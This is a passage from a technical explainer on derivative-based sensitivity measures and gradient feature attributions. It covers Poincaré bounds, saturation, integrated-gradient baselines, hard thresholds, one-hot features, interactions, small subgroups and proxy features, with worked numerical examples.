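The index takes a lot of computation because the model has to run again for every redrawn feature. Gradients take much less, so analysts use them to put an upper limit on the index.

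### The inequality for squared gradients

The best-known limit uses the mean squared gradient, which is the square of the root mean square version of the score:

ν_j = E[(∂f/∂x_j)²]

Ilya Sobol' and Sergei Kucherenko proved in 2009, for uniform and normal inputs, that

D_j ≤ C_j ν_j

where the constant C_j depends only on the distribution of feature j. It is (b − a)²/π² for a feature spread evenly between a and b, and σ² for a normal feature with standard deviation σ. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the result to a large class of continuous distributions.

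The proof fixes every feature except x_j, so the output becomes a function g of x_j alone. By the Poincaré inequality, the variance of g is at most a constant C_j times its mean squared slope. Averaging both sides over the other features gives D_j ≤ C_j ν_j.

For a feature spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Poincaré inequality itself has a short proof. Write g as a sum of cosine waves:

g(x) = c_0 + Σ_n c_n √2 cos(nπx)

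The variance of g is Σ c_n², and its mean squared slope is Σ n²π²c_n². Since n is at least 1, the second sum is at least π² times the first, so the variance is at most the mean squared slope divided by π². Only half a cosine wave reaches this limit. For a straight line with slope s, the limit is s²/π², which is 22 percent higher than the actual variance of s²/12.

The inequality rests on four assumptions:

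- The features are independent. If they are correlated, the variance they share belongs to no single feature.
- The output has no jumps, and both the output and its gradients have finite mean squares.
- The distribution of feature j has no gap, and its tails are not too heavy. Otherwise no finite C_j exists.
- The gradients are averaged over the same distribution as the total effect.

### The inequality for absolute gradients

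The average absolute gradient S_j has an inequality of its own. It limits the mean absolute deviation instead of the variance. Let M_j be the average distance of the output from its median when only feature j varies, averaged over the other features. Then

M_j ≤ K_j S_j, where K_j = max over t of min(F(t), 1 − F(t)) / p(t)

Here p is the density of feature j, and F(t) is the share of samples in which the feature is below t. Saumard and Wellner (2017) give this inequality in *On the isoperimetric constant, covariance inequalities and L_p-Poincaré inequalities in dimension one*, with the best possible constant, 1/K_j, on the other side.

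It has an elementary proof. Let m be the median of the feature, and again let g be the output as a function of that feature alone. The average distance to a point is smallest when the point is the median, so measuring from g(m) instead of the median of g can only increase it. The distance between g(x) and g(m) is at most the absolute slope added up along the way from m to x. A slope at a point t above m affects only the samples beyond t, which are a share 1 − F(t) of the total, and a slope below m affects only a share F(t). Therefore

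E|g − median of g| ≤ ∫ |g′(t)| · min(F(t), 1 − F(t)) dt

Multiplying and dividing by p(t) turns the right-hand side into an average over the data, with K_j as the largest possible factor.

For a feature spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density is 1 and the factor is largest in the middle, so K_j is 1/2. For a normally distributed feature, the factor is also largest at the median, where F is 1/2 and the density is 1/(σ√(2π)), so K_j is σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. Lamboni and colleagues list σ/2 for the normal distribution because their density omits √(2π).

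The table gives both constants for four common distributions. The last two columns compare them with the feature's variance and standard deviation.

| Distribution of the feature | C_j (squared gradients) | K_j (absolute gradients) | C_j / variance | K_j / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from a to b | (b − a)²/π² | (b − a)/2 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Symmetric triangular, half-width h | 0.173h² | h/2 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
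| Normal | σ² | 1.25σ | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Exponential with rate λ | 4/λ² | 1/λ | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, prove that C_j is at least the feature's variance. For the distributions in the table, K_j is between 1 and 1.73 standard deviations. The usual way to remove the effect of units is to multiply each score by the feature's standard deviation, which is therefore close to multiplying it by the constant in the inequality.

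A feature's score proves nothing about its influence unless you also know the constant K_a. The pressure gauge in the power-plant model has a score of 2, but K_a is only 0.05, so its mean absolute deviation is at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

Lamboni and colleagues also study a flood model in which two features have identical gradients. Raising either the dyke or the river bank by one metre lowers the overflow by one metre. Dyke height varies evenly over a two-metre range, whereas bank height varies over one metre and is usually near the middle of its range. The total effect index is 0.276 for the dyke and 0.036 for the bank.

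### Absolute and squared scores can certify different things

A small mean absolute deviation doesn't guarantee a small variance, because a few extreme samples can contribute most of the variance. Suppose the output is 2x in 99% of samples and 2x + 100(y − ½) in the other 1%. An independent third feature determines which formula applies, and x and y are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average absolute gradient is 2 for x and 1 for y, so x ranks first. But the total effect index is 0.04 for x and 0.96 for y. The root mean square gradient is 2 for x and 10 for y, which gives the correct ranking.

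Kucherenko and Iooss connect the two scores through the largest absolute gradient, which we can call L. The mean squared gradient is at most L times the average absolute gradient, so

D_j ≤ C_j · L · S_j

They consider the two scores equivalent in practice. That is reasonable if L is moderate, but in the example L is 100. An analyst who wants to discard features that contribute little variance should use the squared score, or at least also check the largest gradient.

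Many small effects can also add up. *Isoperimetry and symmetrization for logarithmic Sobolev inequalities* (2008) proves the absolute inequality for any number of independent standard normal features, with the length of the gradient vector in place of the absolute slope. That length is at most the sum of the absolute slopes, so the joint mean absolute deviation of a group of features is at most 1.25 times the sum of their scores. For a thousand features that score 0.001 each, the limit is 1.25, which may be too large to justify deleting all of them.

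### Why a high score doesn't prove a large effect

Consider the function f = x + 0.1 sin(100πy), with x and y independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Measure | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute gradient | 1 | 20 |
| Mean squared gradient | 1 | 493 |
| Variance involving the feature | 0.083 | 0.005 |
| Total effect index | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Morris's μ*, four grid levels, step 2/3 | 1 | 0.13 |

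The feature y scores 20 times as high as x but accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance. When a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average absolute gradient equals the total distance the output moves up and down as the feature crosses that range. The sine term goes through 50 cycles and moves a total of 0.4 in each, which adds up to 20, though it never gets further than 0.1 from zero. Doubling the number of cycles would double the score and leave the variance unchanged, so no score, however high, guarantees a total effect of any particular size.

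The two inequalities still hold for y, but they are too loose to be useful. The limit on its variance is 493/π² ≈ 50, but the whole output has a variance of only 0.088. With a large step, Morris's method ranks the features correctly because it compares points many cycles apart.

The problem is general because, in the cosine formula above, the nth wave has a mean squared slope n²π² times its variance, so ν_j gives fast waves far more weight than slow ones. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (Lüthen, Roustant and colleagues, 2023) describes similar sets of waves for other distributions, in which the slowest wave always has the most variance for a given mean squared slope. The paper uses these waves to estimate the total effect itself from gradients, which requires fitting an approximation to the model rather than just averaging the gradients.

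A large effect can be proved from gradients if the slope keeps its direction. For a feature spread evenly from 0 to 1 whose absolute gradient is at least c everywhere, D_j is at least c²/12. For a normal feature, Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, prove a lower limit that uses the signed average gradient w_j:

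σ_j² w_j² ≤ D_j

A high signed average therefore proves a large effect when the features are normal and independent. Kucherenko and Iooss give a weaker limit for features with a nonzero mean, but the stronger one holds for them too, since subtracting the mean changes neither side of the inequality. A signed average of zero proves nothing about the size of the effect, since it is zero both for y in the sine example, which has a small effect, and for b in the power-plant model, which accounts for 21 percent of the variance.

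The lower limit does not hold for uniform features. Suppose a feature is uniform on [0, 1], and the output is flat until the last thousandth of that range, where it rises by 1. The signed average gradient is 1, but the output's variance is less than 0.001.

High scores are more informative when all features enter the model in a similar way. Kucherenko and Iooss use a test function that multiplies eight V-shaped curves of different depths. The total effect indices are 0.788, 0.242, 0.034 and 0.011 for the first four features and 0.0001 for each of the last four. The average absolute gradients are 4, 2, 0.73 and 0.4 for the first four and 0.04 for each of the last four, so both measures rank the features in the same order. Kucherenko and Iooss find that gradient rankings resemble total-effect rankings for linear and nearly linear models but can differ greatly for highly nonlinear ones.

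### A test with 20 inputs

Lamboni and colleagues tested the average squared gradient, ν_j, on a function by Morris with 20 inputs. The first ten inputs have large coefficients, and the first six of these also interact strongly. The last ten have only small random coefficients. Most inputs were uniform, but some had normal, exponential or other distributions. Estimating the total effect indices took 4.4 million runs of the function, and estimating the gradients took 210,000. The table shows six of the inputs. Its fourth column gives the upper limit on the total effect index, which is C_j ν_j divided by the total variance.

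| Input | Distribution | Mean squared gradient ν | Upper limit | Total effect index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Exponential | 31,653 | 7.98 | 0.165 |
| 7 | Uniform | 6,606 | 0.675 | 0.069 |
| 2 | Normal | 2,857 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 9 | Uniform | 2,250 | 0.230 | 0.192 |
| 6 | Uniform | 1,337 | 0.137 | 0.114 |
| 19 | Uniform | 54 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

Input 3 has a mean squared gradient 14 times that of input 9, but a smaller total effect. The two inputs have different distributions, so their gradients are not on the same scale. Multiplying by the constants still doesn't put the two inputs in the right order, and the upper limit of 7.98 on input 3's total effect index is useless because the index can't exceed 1.

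Inputs 7 and 9 are a cleaner comparison because both are uniform from 0 to 1. Input 7 has almost three times the mean squared gradient of input 9, and about a third of its total effect. Input 9 enters the function as a straight line. Input 7 enters through the curve 1.1x/(x + 0.1), which is very steep near zero and then flattens, so most of the range contributes little variance. (The paper prints the denominator as x + 1, but its results fit x + 0.1.)

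Input 3's limit is probably too high more because of its curve than its distribution. Input 7 has the same curve, and its limit is also about ten times too high, although its distribution is uniform. Lamboni and colleagues mainly blame input 3's distribution, since an exponential variable sometimes takes large values.

The average absolute gradient would still be wrong on this pair, but somewhat less so than the squared version. The main terms of inputs 7 and 9 each rise by 40 over the range, so if we ignore interactions, both inputs would score about 40. They would tie even though their real effects differ by a factor of almost three.

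The test clearly separates the ten inert inputs from the other ten. The inert inputs have mean squared gradients between 18 and 54, whereas the lowest value among the others is 1,337. None of the inert inputs has an upper limit above 0.014. Roustant and colleagues suggest treating a feature as unimportant if its limit is below, say, 5 percent. That rule would discard all ten inert inputs and also input 2, whose total effect is only 2.9 percent. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) notes that analysts rarely use gradient scores on their own to measure influence, and mostly use them to find inputs that don't matter.

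### Gaps, heavy tails and dependent features

A low score can be misleading if the feature's range has a gap. Roustant and colleagues describe a feature spread evenly over the intervals 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. If the output is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, the gradient is zero at every sample, but the output's variance is 1/4. The output rises only between 1 and 2, where there are no data. A machine that runs at either low or high load could produce such a feature, and a flag that is either 0 or 1 is the extreme case. The problem also appears in the formula for K_j, which divides by a density that is zero inside the gap.

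Heavy tails also make the constants infinite. This can affect features such as income or the size of insurance claims, for which extreme values are fairly common. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, solve this by multiplying each squared gradient by a weight that depends on the feature's value:

D_j ≤ C_j E[w_j(x_j) (∂f/∂x_j)²]

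Weights can also improve the limit for well-behaved features. If a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and its effect is a straight line, the weight ½x(1 − x) with a constant of 1 gives the exact variance. This weight discounts slopes near the ends of the range because they separate only a few samples from the rest. For the main term of input 7 in Morris's function, it lowers the limit from about ten times the true value to about twice. Heredia and colleagues also estimate weights from the data when a feature's effect is always rising or always falling.

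Replacing a feature's values by their percentile ranks makes its distribution uniform, but Roustant and colleagues show that this can worsen the limit on its total effect. For the sum of two independent standard normal features, the squared inequality gives a limit of exactly 1/2 for each, which is the true index. Converting to ranks leaves the total effects unchanged, but the mean squared gradients and average absolute gradients both become infinite, because a small change in rank near the ends corresponds to a huge change in the original value.

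The independence assumption is the hardest to meet with real data. Heredia relaxes it by requiring independence only between blocks of features, so features in the same block may depend on each other. The inequality then puts an upper limit on the total effect of each block, using the gradients of all the features in it.

Heredia tested this on the flood model with three pairs of dependent inputs, such as the river's flow rate and the roughness of its bed, using only 80 samples per estimate. When the dependence followed a normal pattern, the weighted limits were tighter than the unweighted ones for every block, and they were close to the true values except for the effect of dyke height on cost. With another form of dependence, the limit for flow rate and roughness was also inaccurate. The method can show that a block is unimportant, but it cannot rank the features inside it.

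### Combinations of features

All the scores so far treat features one at a time. The average gradient outer product, the matrix that xRFM computes after fitting, also describes combinations:

G = (1/N) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

Two models can have the same mean squared gradients on the diagonal and differ only in the off-diagonal entries. Let x_1 and x_2 be independent standard normal features, and compare

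f = (x_1 + x_2)² and h = √2 (x_1² + x_2²)

In both models, each feature has an average absolute gradient of 2.26 and a mean squared gradient of 8. The matrix's off-diagonal entry, the mean product of the two features' gradients, is 8 for f and 0 for h. The matrix for f has eigenvalues 16 and 0, and the second is 0 because f stays the same when x_1 rises by as much as x_2 falls. The matrix therefore distinguishes f, which depends only on the sum of its features, from h, which depends on both features separately.

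For independent standard normal features, the squared inequality holds in every direction, not just along the axes, so a combination of features with a small eigenvalue must have little effect. For other distributions, combinations of independent features are generally not independent, so the proof doesn't apply.

Ranking features one at a time misleads most when many features have small effects that add up. Suppose that f = 0.1(x_1 + … + x_100) + 0.2z, where all the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The feature z ranks first with a score of 0.2, and each x scores 0.1, but the x features together account for 96 percent of the variance and z for only 4 percent. The total effect index also ranks z first, so every ranking of single features has this limitation. The average outer product of the gradient with itself is a matrix with one nonzero eigenvalue, and the x features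 make up 96 percent of the squared length of the corresponding eigenvector.

Gradient averages can improve a model as well as describe it. In 2016, Samory Kpotufe and colleagues proposed gradient weighting for predictors that rely on distances between samples, such as nearest-neighbour methods. The method estimates each feature's average absolute gradient from a rough first fit, multiplies the feature by a weight based on that estimate, and fits the predictor again. Nearest neighbours then have to be closer together in the features along which the output changes fastest. This makes sense because the error from using a neighbour's value depends on how fast the output changes between the two samples.

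Recursive feature machines, on which xRFM builds, similarly use the whole matrix G. They fit a kernel machine, compute G, use it to rescale the features and their combinations, and repeat. According to *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, this is especially useful when the target depends nonlinearly on a few combinations of features, or on more than one combination, since a linear model can't learn such a target.

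The method grew out of a claim about ordinary neural networks that Radhakrishnan and colleagues published in 2024. Their 2022 preprint, *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposes that training makes the matrix WᵀW proportional to G, where W contains the weights of the network's first layer. On four classification tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation between the two matrices was above 0.97. The jth diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of the squared first-layer weights for feature j. If the claim holds for a network, ranking features by this sum should give a similar order to ranking them by root mean square gradient. Even when the matrices are highly correlated, the two rankings can differ on features with close scores. The agreement also isn't evidence of influence, since both matrices describe how strongly the network responds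 to small changes.

Repeatedly using a gradient ranking to refit a model on the same data could amplify early mistakes. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) proves that, for the linear version of the method, the estimation error does not accumulate from one round to the next.

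## When do a trained network's gradients misstate a feature's influence?

Rapid oscillation can make a feature's score much higher than its influence, and a gap in the data can make it much lower. A trained network's gradients also misstate influence in several other ways, most of which an analyst can detect by changing a feature by a realistic amount and rerunning the model. Sarpong and Commey warn that people can also deliberately alter a model's gradient explanations while leaving its predictions almost unchanged.

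### Saturation

A feature saturates when the output stops responding to it beyond some value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

The effect on a ranking depends on how many samples lie on the flat part. Suppose x is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the model also contains an independent feature y, spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a slope of 0.2. The gradient for x is 1 in a tenth of the samples and 0 in the rest, so x scores 0.1 and ranks below y, which scores 0.2. But x can change the output by as much as 1, compared with 0.2 for y, and it accounts for 90 percent of the output's variance.

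Saturation therefore lowers the score. Multiplying each score by the feature's standard deviation happens to correct the order here, giving 0.29 for x and 0.06 for y, because x has a long range. It would not help if all the x values above 1 lay between 1 and 1.1. The outputs would have the same distribution, but the scaled score of x would be only 0.02.

Saturation is common in real networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, gradually dimmed 30 random photographs to black and recorded the probability that the image classifier GoogleNet gave to its top class. For most photographs, the probability was nearly flat from a fifth of the original brightness upward. The class scores levelled off too, so differentiating them instead of the probabilities solves only part of the problem. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to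 its input features* reports a photograph of a fireboat for which the network's probability was 0.999961, but the gradients multiplied by the pixel values added up to only 0.000046.

The extent of saturation varies between networks. In one that screens molecules for drug activity, the output was flat only over the last tenth of the way from an all-zero input to the real one. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features shrink only once the network has learned those features well, in which case even a highly accurate network can saturate.

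Saturation can be detected by plotting the output as one feature moves across its observed range while the others stay at a sample's own values. A curve that rises and then flattens, with most samples on the flat part, suggests saturation. If there are too many features to plot, an alternative is to replace each feature's value with that of a random other sample and compare the average change in output with its average absolute gradient.

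The dimming experiment is weaker evidence about influence than about saturation, because people rarely give a classifier photographs that are almost black. If x in the example never fell below 1, its gradient would correctly be zero at every sample, since x would have no influence within its actual range. The score is misleading only if some samples lie on the slope and most lie beyond it.

### Integrated gradients and the cost of a baseline

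Integrated gradients deal with saturation by including the slope before the output flattens. For x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output. Sarpong and Commey give a smooth example, f = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the gradient is only 0.034, but the attribution is 0.993, the full change in output from x = 0.

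Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per sample, compared with one for the plain gradient. If the attributions don't add up to the change in output from the baseline, the path needs more steps.

The larger drawback is that you have to choose a baseline. The table compares the scores of x and y in the example above, with x spread evenly from 0 to 10. For integrated gradients, the score is the average absolute attribution.

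| Measure | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute gradient | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline at each feature's mean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over baselines drawn from the data | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Variance involving the feature | 0.031 | 0.003 |

With a baseline of zero, x scores almost ten times as high as y. With the means as the baseline, they tie, because the output is flat at the mean of x, and changing x from its mean to its actual value doesn't change the output in nine samples out of ten. Scores from different baselines measure different things, so Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as a failure only when researchers don't state their baseline or present the result as the only correct one.

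A fixed baseline also gives zero attribution to any feature whose value equals the baseline, even if that feature matters. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zero, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0. Similarly, a black baseline gives no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale in an image.

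One remedy, called expected gradients, is to draw many baselines from the data and average the results. *FRInGe* (2026) describes it as more stable in practice than using any single baseline. It also compares each sample with values that really occur, which is an advantage when ranking features by influence. Results can differ greatly from one single baseline to another. In an experiment with 500 photographs in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), integrated gradients scored 0.16 on a standard test with an all-zero baseline and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

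Integrated gradients can also miss a feature entirely. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2), which is flat wherever the two features add up to less than 2. If the sample and the baseline both lie in that region, every gradient on the path between them is zero, so both attributions are zero. A baseline whose features add up to more than 2 would give different attributions.

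Mathematical arguments for integrated gradients don't settle which baseline to use. Researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaces these claims with four sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients among methods that compare a sample with a given baseline.

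### Hard thresholds

A hard threshold reduces the score to zero. If a model approves every loan applicant with an income above 30,000 dollars and rejects everyone else, its output is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the gradient is zero for every applicant even though the decision depends entirely on income. Decision trees and random forests consist entirely of such steps.

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend replacing derivatives with differences over a real step h:

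f(x_j + h, other features unchanged) − f(x)

If incomes are spread evenly from 10,000 to 50,000 dollars and h is 5,000, the step moves one applicant in eight across the threshold, so the average absolute difference is 0.125. The share of applicants whose result changes also reflects how many are close to the threshold. Morris's elementary effects, which ranked the features correctly in the sine example, also use differences over a large step.

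The analyst has to choose the step size. One standard deviation is common, but a large step can take samples outside the range of the data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on values of x from −5 to 5 and then raised every sample by 1. The differences in prediction were irregular for samples above 4, because the forest had no training data beyond 5. They suggest leaving out samples that are already outside the range and shortening steps that would leave it. A difference also doesn't show how the prediction changes between its two ends, so they add a measure, similar to R², of how closely the model follows a straight line between them.

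Neural networks usually learn a steep slope rather than a true step, and the score of a steep slope is correct on average but can be far too high or too low in any one dataset. Suppose the output is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.5))), and x is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The true average of the absolute gradient is 1, the same as for a straight line from 0 to 1, but nearly all of it comes from about 1 percent of the range. With 100 samples, there is a 30 percent chance that none falls within 0.006 of the threshold at 0.5, in which case the score averages about 0.005. A single sample exactly at the threshold has a gradient of 250 and would raise the score to at least 2.5.

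A quick check is to count the samples where a feature's gradient is near zero. If it is near zero at every sample, but changing the feature by a realistic amount often changes the output, the model has a threshold between the samples.

### Binary and categorical features

The gradient can also greatly overstate the influence of a feature that is always 0 or 1. The function f = 3x² − 3x is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so switching the feature never changes the output. But its gradient, 6x − 3, is −3 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1. The average absolute gradient is therefore 3, so this feature ranks above one with a slope of 2 despite having no effect.

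The score can also be far too low. This happens when the output follows a steep S-shaped curve between a binary flag's two values, because the curve is nearly flat at both of them. Training data contain only those two values, so they determine the difference between the outputs but not the slopes.

The analyst can avoid both errors by switching the feature from 0 to 1 and recording the change in output, which is 0 for 3x² − 3x. Integrated gradients from 0 to 1 give the same answer when no other feature changes, because the attribution must then equal the difference in output. This holds even though the calculation includes slopes at values such as 0.4, which no real sample has.

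Categorical features with more than two values add another problem. A model usually receives them as one-hot columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. DNA has four columns at each position, for A, C, G and T. Because the columns always sum to 1, adding the same amount to all four gradients does not change the prediction for any valid sequence. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) describes this shared part of the gradient as noise, because no data constrain it, and proposes subtracting the mean of the four gradients from each.

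This can reverse the order of two positions, as in the example below. The last column gives the gradient-based estimate of the largest change in output from replacing one letter with another.

| Position | Gradients for A, C, G, T | Average absolute gradient | After correction | Largest effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |

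The shared part can raise or lower the score. The largest corrections that Majdandzic and colleagues saw were reductions at positions where all four gradients had the same sign, as at position 1 above. They also measured the angle between the gradients and the directions that valid changes can take. In each gradient map from networks trained on artificial DNA, this angle exceeded 60 degrees at about 5 to 15 percent of positions and 30 degrees at 20 to 40 percent. Larger random starting weights made the problem worse.

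They also planted known patterns in the artificial DNA and trained each network 50 times from different starting points. The correction consistently brought both plain-gradient and integrated-gradient maps closer to the planted patterns. This is good evidence against the argument in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* that fractional one-hot inputs are safe because the network treats them as ordinary numbers between 0 and 1. The network accepts such inputs, but its behaviour on them can be arbitrary.

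Subtracting the plain mean works only if the columns are still coded as 0 and 1. If the columns were standardised separately, the analyst should first convert the gradients back to the original units. Even a corrected gradient is a slope at one point, so it may not predict what happens when one category replaces another. Majdandzic and colleagues note that replacing letters one at a time and rerunning the model avoids the problem completely. For a sequence of 200 letters, this takes 600 extra forward passes.

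For ordinary tables, Scholbeck and colleagues propose a similar comparison. The analyst picks a reference category, switches every sample in another category to the reference, and records the change in output. Each comparison then includes a real sample, but the altered sample may still be an implausible combination, such as a pregnant man.

*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026), which presents a method for medical tables, instead treats the gradient as undefined for categorical features. It scores them by attention weights, the weights a network gives its inputs when it combines them. Attention weights can score every type of feature, but they don't measure changes in output, so they can't be put on the same scale as gradients.

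### Interactions

Let f = xy, where x and y are independent and each is equally often 1 and −1. The gradient with respect to x is y, so it is 1 in half the samples and −1 in the other half. The signed average is therefore zero for both features, even though both affect f. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 1 for each feature, which correctly reflects their effect.

If x and y are each either −1 or 1, both features score 1 in the model xy and in the model x + y. In x + y, raising x from −1 to 1 always raises the output by 2. In xy, the same change raises the output by 2 if y is 1 and lowers it by 2 if y is −1. The scores don't show whether each feature has its own effect or whether one feature's effect depends on the other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a limitation of all importance scores, including their own. For example, a molecule may bind to its target only if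 it contains certain atoms joined by certain bonds, and a list of separate scores can't express that condition.

One way to detect an interaction is to average the signed gradient for x separately for each value of y. For the product, the averages are 1 and −1, whereas for the sum they are both 1. Another way, based on the differences of Scholbeck and colleagues, is to change both features together. Starting from x = y = −1, raising either feature to 1 lowers the product by 2, but raising both leaves it unchanged. For the sum, raising either feature adds 2 and raising both adds 4. With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs to check, or 4,950 for 100 features, so it makes sense to begin with features whose gradients vary a lot between samples.

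Interactions can also lower the score when one feature can stand in for another. Suppose that a bank's model flags a payment if it is unusually large or goes to a new recipient:

f = x + y − xy

Suppose a network flags a payment when either of two conditions holds, and its output is x + y − xy, where x and y are each 1 if the corresponding condition holds and 0 otherwise. When both conditions hold, both gradients are zero, because either condition is enough to flag the payment. If each condition holds independently in 90 percent of a set of suspicious payments, each feature's average absolute gradient over that set is only 0.1. Switching one feature at a time also changes the output for only 10 percent of the payments, but switching both off always clears a flagged payment. When both conditions hold, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give each feature half the credit.

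Methods can disagree about how to divide such credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, which limits the output, while Shapley attribution gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective. The plain gradients, 1 and 0, agree with integrated gradients.

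### Small groups

A feature that is decisive for a few people can rank low because the average includes everyone else. Suppose the gradient for potassium intake is 5 for the 2 percent of patients with kidney failure and 0 for all others. Its average is 0.1, so it ranks below a feature with a gradient of 0.2 for everyone. The root mean square would rank potassium intake first, with 0.71 against 0.2, but wouldn't show which patients have the large gradients.

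*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) examined how averaging can misrepresent a feature's influence, using Shapley attributions, which analysts also usually summarize by their average absolute value. The paper's model predicted from US census records whether a person earned at least 50,000 dollars a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average absolute attribution but second by range (the largest attribution minus the smallest), because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third on average, although it was among the three most important features for only 20 percent of people. Hours worked had a much lower average but was in the top three for 34 percent.

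All ten machine-learning developers interviewed used rankings by average absolute attribution in their work. Seven then tried several rankings side by side, and five of the seven looked for features on which the rankings disagreed. One developer noticed a group of patients with impossibly low blood pressure readings, which probably meant missing or mistyped values. Several developers worried that comparing rankings would take too much time.

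The choice of summary matters for very small groups. Okeson and colleagues also used the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which is less sensitive to single outliers. In the potassium example, that range would miss the 2 percent of patients with kidney failure, whereas the 99th percentile of the absolute gradient would be 5.

If the analyst knows which groups to look at, the simplest remedy is to score each group separately. Among patients with kidney failure, potassium scores 5 and would probably come first. In a dataset of 1,000 patients, however, this score depends on only 20 of them. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) takes this approach, combining integrated gradients separately for each class.

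If the groups are unknown, you can look for them by clustering. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) rescaled each sample's absolute attributions to add up to 1, measured how much the resulting rankings differed between samples, and grouped samples with similar rankings. The most central sample of each group then represented it.

In a test on artificial data, only feature A predicted the class for half the samples, and only feature B for the rest. The method split 2,000 test samples into groups of 953 and 1,047. A had 93 percent of the weight in the first group, and B had 95 percent in the second, whereas a single average would have shown only that both features matter. When A was the predictive feature for 75 percent of the samples, the method put 72 percent in the corresponding group.

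This was an easy test. Both features ranged from 0 to 2 in the first group and from 3 to 5 in the second, so clustering the raw data would also have separated the groups. The smallest group was a quarter of the data, so the result is weak evidence that the method could find a group that makes up only 2 percent. Rescaling also gives full weight to samples where the output hardly responds to any feature.

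Newer methods split the data by feature values instead. Scholbeck and colleagues fit a small decision tree that predicts how much each sample's output changes after a step in the input, so that the outputs of samples in the same branch change by similar amounts. xRFM also splits the data, then computes a separate ranking for each part. Each group can then be described by a rule, such as kidney function below a certain level, which a doctor can check and apply to new patients.

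### Proxies and causes

A score can match a feature's influence on the prediction and still misstate the feature's effect on the real outcome. A proxy, which is only correlated with the real cause, can score high, while the cause itself scores low because it is poorly measured.

For example, suppose that air pollution alone determines how many people go to hospital with breathing problems. A model has two features, the reading of a cheap pollution sensor and the number of face masks sold, since people buy more masks when the air is bad. Let pollution have a variance of 1, and let both features equal pollution plus independent noise, with a variance of 1 for the sensor and 0.25 for mask sales. If everything is normally distributed and one unit of pollution causes one unit of admissions, the best possible prediction is

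admissions = 0.17 × sensor reading + 0.67 × mask sales

Mask sales score four times as high as the sensor reading. Giving them more weight improves the model's predictions, because they track pollution more closely. But banning masks would lower only the predicted admissions, not the actual ones, because the air would be no cleaner. Reducing pollution by one unit would lower admissions by one unit, which neither gradient shows.

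None of the checks described above would reveal this error, because larger steps, switched values and integrated gradients all measure how the model responds, and the model does respond to mask sales. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either. If the two features were almost perfectly correlated, training might not determine how to divide the weight between them.

Sarpong and Commey list causal claims that they say published applied papers have made, such as that one feature matters more than another to the underlying phenomenon. Such claims need separate evidence, most directly from an experiment that changes the feature in the real world and measures the outcome. Without an experiment, an analyst has to draw a diagram of which variables cause which, and a causal reading of the attributions is then only as reliable as that diagram and the model's fit to the data. In the example, a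 correct diagram would have an arrow from pollution to mask sales and none from mask sales to admissions, so the analyst would know to ignore mask sales, the highest-scoring feature, when deciding what to change.

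## How many samples does a stable order need?

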